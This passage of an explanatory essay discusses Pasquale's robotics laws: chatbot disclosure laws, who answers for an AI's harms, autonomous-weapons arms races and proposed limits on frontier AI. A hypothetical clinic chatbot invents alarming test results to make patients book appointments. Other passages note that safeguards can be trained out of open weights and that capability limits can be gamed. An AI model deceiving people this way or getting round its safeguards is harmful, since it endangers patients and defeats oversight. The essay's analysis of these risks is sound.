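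A ban on imitated feeling depends on the claim that machines don't have feelings, because a machine that really felt sad would not be counterfeiting sadness. A duty to disclose doesn't require that claim, since someone who thinks chatbots deserve moral consideration can still want to know when she is talking to one.

### Finding someone to answer for the machine

A salon owner who knows that the caller is a machine still doesn't know whose machine it is. The fourth law, which Pasquale first proposed in his 2017 reply to Balkin, would require the machine to disclose this. In the book excerpt, Pasquale also says that the original creator should build in constraints that prevent bad outcomes and record, for example in audit logs, what influences the system as it changes. Anyone who hacks or disables the constraints becomes responsible for the harm the robot then does.

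Pasquale told Joseph that there should never be a truly autonomous AI, because every system must have people who are responsible for it and can check anything it does. Some researchers think of advanced AI as "mind children", which would suggest that its makers aren't responsible for its actions, just as we don't hold parents responsible for their children's crimes. Pasquale replies that a simulated will is very different from a real one. Cannon sees the same prejudice in this reply and would hold engineers responsible within limits, as parents may be.

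Pasquale's argument about punishment is more practical. A court could switch off a machine or seize the money it controls, and an engineer could lower the score it gives to similar actions in future, but the machine would feel no remorse. The law has ways to punish people, so he wants a person or company behind every machine. He told Onians that even a company may not be enough, because Facebook had paid fines without any individual losing money or going to prison.

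### A clinic's chatbot

Suppose a clinic has a chatbot on its website that answers questions and books appointments. A six-person firm built it on an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and change. A large laboratory trained and released that model. On a Sunday night, a patient writes that her chest feels tight. The chatbot offers her an appointment on Tuesday, and she has a heart attack on Monday.

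The laboratory and the firm both created the chatbot. The clinic controls it from day to day, because it decides what the chatbot may discuss and can switch it off, but the firm also has some control if it sends updates. Ownership depends on the contracts. The firm may own its code and license it to the clinic, while the laboratory keeps some rights in the model. Pasquale's wording in the book excerpt allows for more than one creator, controller and owner, so it covers all three organizations. A notice listing them would satisfy the fourth law, but the patient still wouldn't know which one made the mistake.

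She needs the records to find that out. Suppose the original model responded to reports of chest pain with advice to call an ambulance. If clinic staff added an instruction never to send patients elsewhere, Pasquale's rule about disabling constraints makes the clinic responsible. But the firm may have retrained the model on thousands of booking conversations without checking whether it still gave that advice. The rule fits this case less well, since nobody at the firm set out to disable anything. A court would have to decide whether carelessness is enough to make the firm responsible.

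Open weights also make the creator's duty hard to fulfill. The laboratory can't log what happens to copies on other people's computers, and anyone who has the weights can remove the safeguards with further training. A strict reading of Pasquale's rule might stop laboratories from releasing open weights. A milder version would have each party record its own changes and pass the record on with the product.

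### When the machine disobeys

Suppose the clinic and the firm were both careful. They told the chatbot to fill empty appointments and forbade it to discuss test results, but it starts inventing bad results that frighten patients into coming in. Chesterman (2021) writes in *Responsibility* that legal systems typically try to deter identifiable persons from certain conduct or to allocate losses to them. Naming the owner helps allocate losses because it gives the patients somebody to sue. They also know who can switch the chatbot off. Naming the owner is less effective as a deterrent, since the owner never wanted this behavior, but the risk of a lawsuit can still affect how much testing the owner pays for and whether the owner uses the chatbot at all.

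It is less certain that the patients would win. Turner, in *Responsibility for AI*, explains that negligence, product liability and other existing rules are hard to apply when an AI acts in ways people can't foresee. An owner who took reasonable care might owe nothing unless strict liability applied.

In October 2025, California's governor signed Assembly Bill 316, which prevents AI developers and users from arguing in civil suits that the AI caused the harm autonomously (O'Melveny, *California Continues its Push to Regulate AI*, 2025). The law is close to Pasquale's principle that there is always somebody behind the machine, although defendants may still argue that nobody could have foreseen the harm.

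Naming the responsible party also does little for victims if that party can't pay damages. Liability for one heart attack could bankrupt a firm of six people, so the fourth law would work better with compulsory insurance, as for cars. The law also offers little help against a copy that somebody stole or released anonymously. Pasquale accepts that some robots may escape their creators' control, but he hopes that requiring a responsible party will discourage people from starting such projects.

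### Disclosure laws in force

California's bot disclosure law, in force since July 2019, would not have covered Duplex. As passed in 2018, it forbids using a bot online to mislead people about its artificial identity in order to influence a purchase or a vote. It doesn't apply to phone calls, or to bots that pose as people for other reasons.

Newer American laws deal with companion chatbots, which keep up a relationship with the user over many conversations. California's SB 243, in force since January 1, 2026, covers systems "capable of meeting a user's social needs" and exempts bots that perform only certain tasks (Lisson, Feinstein and Floyd, *SB 243*). The clinic's chatbot would probably be exempt. Companies must disclose that a companion is an AI and, TechInformed reports, remind children of it every three hours. Users injured by a violation may sue. In September 2026 California added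 Adam's Law, which requires companies to determine every user's age or give everyone the protections meant for minors (Eichen and Leong, *Adam's Law*, 2026). Tobey, Carr and Atleson counted three states with companion laws in effect and nine more whose laws start in 2027 (*What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers*, 2026).

Disclosure is a common theme of these laws, but New York has gone further for children. Governor Kathy Hochul signed a law on October 28, 2026 that restricts twelve kinds of chatbot features for users under 18, starting January 1, 2027. Developers may not design chatbots that pretend to be human with children (LaCasse, *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*). The restrictions also cover simulated emotions, flattery and the use of things a child confided earlier (Brinsa, 2026, *New York Told Chatbots to Stop Pretending to Care*). The bill's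 sponsor described chatbots that act sad when a child puts them aside, so that the child feels guilty and keeps talking. Pasquale's objection to the mechanical classmate applies directly to such chatbots. The state attorney general can sue, and Levy (2026), in *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*, reports that the penalties could include shutting the chatbot down.

New York's law restricts machines from imitating feelings with children, even when the child knows the feelings are artificial. It leaves adults free to choose such machines, as Pasquale would in their private lives. But Brinsa points out that companies must treat every user as a child until they have evidence otherwise. Adults who don't want to prove their age will get the child's version.

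The European Union's rules are broader. Under Article 50 of its AI Act, companies that provide chatbots must make sure users know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious. The law firm Goodwin, in *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026), explains that the duty took effect on August 2, 2026, although amendments that July postponed the Act's rules for high-risk systems. The amendments' only delay to Article 50 gave systems already on the market until December 2 to start marking generated text, images, audio and video in a form that software can detect. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

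The European Commission's non-binding *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) interpret "obvious" narrowly. There must be almost no doubt that a person is dealing with AI, and it isn't enough that people know chatbots exist. Even a lifelike robot pet needs a disclosure. One clear notice at the start will usually do, but AI companions will probably have to repeat it because users may grow attached to them. Police may use undercover AI agents where the law authorizes it.

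The guidelines also cover AI agents that make bookings. These agents must disclose that they are artificial and whom they are acting for. In Europe today, Duplex would have to tell the salon that it was an AI calling for a particular customer. That would satisfy the second law, at least as a duty to disclose, but only part of the fourth, because Duplex would not have to name Google.

In the clinic example, the laboratory would have no duties under Article 50 if it released only the model, since the guidelines treat a model as a component, not a complete AI system. The firm would have to inform patients if it sold the chatbot under its own name. If the clinic had commissioned the chatbot and offered it under the clinic's name, the clinic would have to inform them. Either way, the patient would learn that she was talking to an AI that acted for the clinic, but not necessarily who had built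 it.

### Campaign videos and invented journalists

A political ad can satisfy one of the two laws and break the other. A campaign might pay for a video made with AI and not disclose the AI. If the AI only supplied stock footage, such as a wheat field, the video may not break the second law, because the footage doesn't imitate a person. A fabricated monologue by a rival candidate would clearly counterfeit a person.

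The fourth law is closer to being met here, because American campaigns generally have to state in paid ads who paid for them. Viewers could often find out who was behind a video without learning that it was artificial, whereas chatbot laws usually require a bot to disclose that it is artificial but not who is behind it. In Europe, Article 50 would require a campaign to disclose a deepfake of a rival, but would exempt a private person who made the same video for purely personal reasons and posted it on social media.

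A covert influence campaign would break both laws. Suppose a foreign government invents several journalists, has a commercial chatbot write articles under their names, and offers the articles to news sites. Readers would not know that a machine wrote the articles or which government was behind them.

A disclosure law would hardly stop people who want to hide and are beyond the reach of the target country's courts. Cannon's objection is strong here, since propagandists made up fake journalists long before AI, and an editor who checked that a contributor existed would catch a fake one whether a person or an AI wrote the articles. But if the company that runs the chatbot keeps records of its use, it could trace the articles to the operators' accounts and close those accounts, which is roughly how Pasquale's records are supposed to work. If the operators ran an open-weight model on their own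 computers, no company would have those records.

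## Autonomous weapons and other arms races

Pasquale's third law, which says that robots and AI should not intensify zero-sum arms races, also applies to covert influence campaigns. In the book excerpt, Pasquale says governments must find new ways to limit the development of technologies for disinformation, automated cyberattacks, and new weapons. His main example is autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision.

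### Weapons that choose their own targets

Pasquale warns that facial recognition databases and cheap micro-drones could together make "an anonymous global assassination force". He also thinks AI makes it more dangerous to fall behind a rival. The new weapons can be precise, numerous and quick to deploy, so a country that waits to see what its rival builds may have no time to respond.

He told Onians that this kind of spending is "money down a hole". One side builds a robot that can detect an attack by the other side's robots, the other side builds one that can tell when it has been detected, and the process never ends. Suppose an army attacks with drones that pilots steer by radio. The enemy jams the signal, so the army adds software that lets the drones find targets on their own, and the enemy copies it. Neither army is ahead, but both now have drones that kill without a human decision,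 even if neither wanted them.

The argument works best for rivals of similar strength, since a rich country may keep its lead over a poor one for years. Pasquale told Joseph that escalating investment in killer robots can end only in "the chaos of slaughter" or in a "frozen order guaranteed by mechanical intimidation". The frozen order could be a world where one side has won the race. The winner would not have wasted its money, so the objection to that outcome has to be that one side dominates the other.

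Pasquale adds that police and governments may turn military technology on their own citizens. His examples are police forces that want to scan crowds for criminals and China's use of surveillance data to decide who may board a train. These are serious concerns, but the third law would not forbid such surveillance, because a government can spy on its citizens without being in an arms race.

### An example with two countries

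A small table with invented numbers can illustrate Pasquale's argument about rivals. Countries A and B each decide whether to build autonomous weapons. Each cell lists A's payoff first.

| | B holds back | B arms |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A arms | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B holds back, A gets 4 by arming and 3 by holding back. If B arms, A gets 2 by arming and 1 by holding back. Whatever B does, A does better by arming, and the same is true of B. So both arm and get 2 each, although both would prefer the 3 they would get if neither armed. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

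Each country starts with a payoff of 3 from living in peace, and arming costs 1. A country that arms alone gains 2 in power and its rival loses 2, so it gets 3 − 1 + 2 = 4 and the rival gets 3 − 2 = 1. If both arm, neither gains any power and each gets 3 − 1 = 2. The contest for power is zero-sum, but the spending lowers the countries' combined payoff from 6 to 5 if one arms and to 4 if both do. A and B have a reason to negotiate because an agreement can save that money. They would have no such reason if the whole game were zero-sum.

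A country that obeys the third law while its rival ignores it gets a payoff of 1, the lowest in the table. The law therefore needs a limit that binds both countries.

A promise alone won't hold, because each country still gains by breaking it. Suppose both promise to hold back, A arms in secret, and B has a probability *p* of finding out in time to arm as well. A gets 2 if B finds out and 4 if B doesn't, so cheating brings A an average of 2*p* + 4(1 − *p*) = 4 − 2*p*. Keeping the promise brings A 3, which is better than cheating only if *p* is greater than one half. With these numbers, inspectors have to catch more than half of violations in time for the other country to arm.

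Inspectors also need something to measure. In the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union limited their missile defenses because better defenses on one side would prompt the other to build more missiles. The treaty at first allowed each country two sites with up to 100 interceptors apiece, and each could check the other's compliance by satellite. It lasted until the United States withdrew in 2002. Autonomy is much harder to measure, because a drone that waits for a pilot's order can look exactly like one that doesn't, and a software update can remove the need for the order. Audit logs of the kind Pasquale recommends could record who approved each attack, but an army is unlikely to show them to its enemy.

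### Would states agree to a limit?

The reviewer on PhilArchive calls the chapter on war the least worked-out in the book. The reviewer objects that military AI races were under way long before Pasquale wrote, and that the US Department of Defense has sponsored AI research for decades. South Korea's border already had robot sentries. Because "Militaries are preparing for the next war, not next world," the reviewer thinks that only arguments about immediate consequences could persuade militaristic governments that autonomous weapons are against their interests.

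Pasquale's complaint about wasted money partly answers the objection, since governments are spending the money now. It gives A and B a reason to negotiate, but it gives neither a reason to hold back alone, because in the example arming is worth its cost to each country whatever the other does. The reviewer is right that Pasquale needs more than this to persuade one government to hold back alone. The objection that a race has already begun is weaker, since both superpowers were already building missile defenses when they agreed to limit them.

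The waste may also be smaller than Pasquale suggests. The defense analyst Paul Scharre told Luisa Rodriguez in an October 2025 interview that AI accounts for only about 1% of the US defense budget. That is still more than $8 billion a year. Scharre sees militaries competing to adopt the technology best, rather than to spend the most. If arming cost each country in the example only 0.1, a race would leave both with 2.9 instead of 3, and saving money would be a weak reason for a treaty. The danger of the weapons themselves would be a stronger reason. For example, a clash between two automated forces could escalate before anyone can stop it.

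Scharre considers a total ban unrealistic because autonomous weapons are too useful to armies. He recommends "circuit breakers", a term for the stock exchange mechanisms that automatically halt trading when prices fall too fast. He expects AI to be adopted fastest and most dangerously in cyberwarfare, which already moves at machine speed. Limits would be especially hard to verify there because satellites can't detect an attack program on a server.

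Past arms control offers Pasquale some support. In *AI and Arms Control*, the American think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2022) describes arms control as the exception among states, but counts the ban on permanently blinding lasers as a clear success. Countries agreed to that ban in 1995, before any army depended on such lasers. CNAS considers a ban on all military AI infeasible because the technology has so many civilian uses, but thinks states could prohibit or regulate particular applications.

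CNAS also notes that rivals sometimes restrain themselves without a written agreement. In the example, this can happen if A and B face the same choice every year. If A arms, it gets 4 instead of 3 in the first year. If B then arms too, A gets 2 instead of 3 every year after that, and by the third year it has lost more than it gained. Both can therefore have a selfish reason to hold back, as long as each can see what the other is doing.

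### The 2026 talks in Geneva

In November 2026, members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the treaty that contains the laser ban, spent a week in Geneva discussing autonomous weapons. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed starting negotiations on rules to prevent or limit killing by machines without human control. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had set 2026 as the deadline for starting these negotiations. Halfway through the meeting, the campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 countries in favor of binding rules (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). The United States, Russia and Israel opposed such rules, according to The News International's *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules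 within two years* (2026).

The meeting ended after four in the morning on November 21. The countries agreed to work on a possible accord by 2028 but did not decide whether it would be legally binding, so they have not yet agreed on a limit or on a way to measure or check one. The Swiss chair, Julien Thoeni, called the deal a significant achievement. A diplomat from a country that wanted new laws told reporters it was "disappointing but could have been much worse".

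The convention has 128 members and decides by consensus, so any one of them can block a deal, including the countries that expect to gain most from the weapons. The News International reports that some observers and former military officials want states to consider a separate process that wouldn't require every member's consent. Supporters of a ban on landmines took that route in 1997, without the United States, Russia or China. But such a treaty can leave its members without a weapon that their rivals still have. Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states have since left the landmine treaty, citing the threat from Russia.

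Delay makes a ban harder, because armies resist giving up weapons they already use. Activists told ABC News that armed drones able to strike targets independently have appeared in some conflicts, though not yet on a large scale.

### Maven and the school in Minab

A ban on weapons that attack without a human decision might not cover Maven, an AI-enabled targeting system from the American company Palantir, because it helps officers find and choose targets but does not fire at them. The United States used Maven in the war it and Israel began against Iran on February 28, 2026. The Innovator's *The Rise Of Killer Machines* reports nearly 900 strikes in the first twelve hours, with AI involved in almost every part of the operation. According to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026), Maven helped strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours.

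One strike in the war killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Newsweek describes press reports in which US officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. The Pentagon had not released its findings by November 26. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). Maven reportedly ran Claude, an AI model made by the American company Anthropic, at the time. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision, but did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike, according to The Next Web.

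Palantir and the officials could both be right. If the intelligence was out of date, the software could have worked as designed and still suggested the school, and the officers could have trusted the software too much. Until the Pentagon publishes its findings, outsiders can't tell whether this happened.

A thousand targets in a day is one every 86 seconds, but officers may have spent much longer on each, since many people can work at once and planners can choose targets in advance. Seven people working around the clock could review them all at ten minutes per target. The kind of arms race that the third law opposes can start when the enemy has a similar system. An army that cuts its review to five minutes can approve twice as many targets with the same staff, which gives its enemy a reason to do the same. Both armies then make more mistakes without gaining a lasting advantage.

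### Borrowers, traders and advertisers

Pasquale also applies the third law to what he calls "everyday arms races", in which people and firms spend money or give up privacy only to keep up with competitors. Chappe finds several in the book, including technology firms competing for data and individuals competing for better ratings and rankings.

One example he gave Joseph is borrowers who reveal more about themselves to get better loans. Suppose a bank would have to charge three borrowers 6%, 8% and 10% to cover the risk that they won't repay. It can't tell them apart, so it charges all three 8%. The safest borrower then shows the bank her spending records and gets her loan at 6%. The bank now charges the other two 9%, the average for their risk. The 8% borrower shows his records too, which leaves the last borrower paying 10%. The safest borrower's gain equals the riskiest borrower's loss,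 and the middle borrower still pays 8% but has given up his privacy.

A law could stop this by forbidding banks to ask for the records, and a court could enforce it. The safest borrowers would then pay more than their risk justifies. A bank that sees more data may also lend to someone it would otherwise refuse, in which case the contest isn't purely zero-sum. A regulator would have to decide which effect is larger.

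High-frequency share trading is easier to regulate. If a firm reacts to news a millionth of a second before its competitors, it can buy at the old price, so trading firms all pay for faster connections. A regulator could make exchanges collect orders for a tenth of a second and then match them all at one price. A lead of a millionth of a second would be worth almost nothing, and the regulator could use the exchanges' own clocks to check whether they were following the rule.

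Pasquale's last example is the automated exchanges on which small businesses bid for advertising space. If two florists in the same town each double their bids for the same customers, they may divide those customers as before and pay twice as much. Pasquale calls companies such as Google, Facebook and Amazon "parasitic middlemen" because they collect this money. These companies have a reason to keep the race going. The florists can't easily end it, because an agreement between competitors to hold down their bids could violate antitrust law. A government would probably have to limit the bidding.

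### A limit for AI laboratories

AI laboratories are in a similar contest because each has a reason to train stronger models when its competitors do. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed on November 30, 2026, that laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits would change over time, and a laboratory would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before passing one. Altman and Brockman said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control.

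A stronger model can help doctors and scientists whoever builds it first, so the contest among AI laboratories is not purely zero-sum. Limiting it would save wasted effort but also give up some benefits, and the case for a limit depends mainly on how dangerous the models are. The limit would have to be mutual, because a laboratory that held back alone would risk losing customers and influence to the others.

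OpenAI suggested perplexity as the measure, which expresses how well a model predicts text. A model that always gives the correct next word a one in eight chance has a perplexity of 8, and a lower number is better. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), where he published Anthropic's own figures and offered to collaborate. Kaplan argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable, is easy to game, and would push laboratories toward more reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for completing tasks. Such training could make a model a much better programmer without making it better at predicting text, so a laboratory could stay within the limit while its models became more capable.

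Even with a better measure, the results would be hard to check. Laboratories can publish their own figures, as Anthropic did, but they often haven't released their strongest models. Outside testers would need access to those models too, and each laboratory would have to grant it before knowing whether its competitors would do the same.
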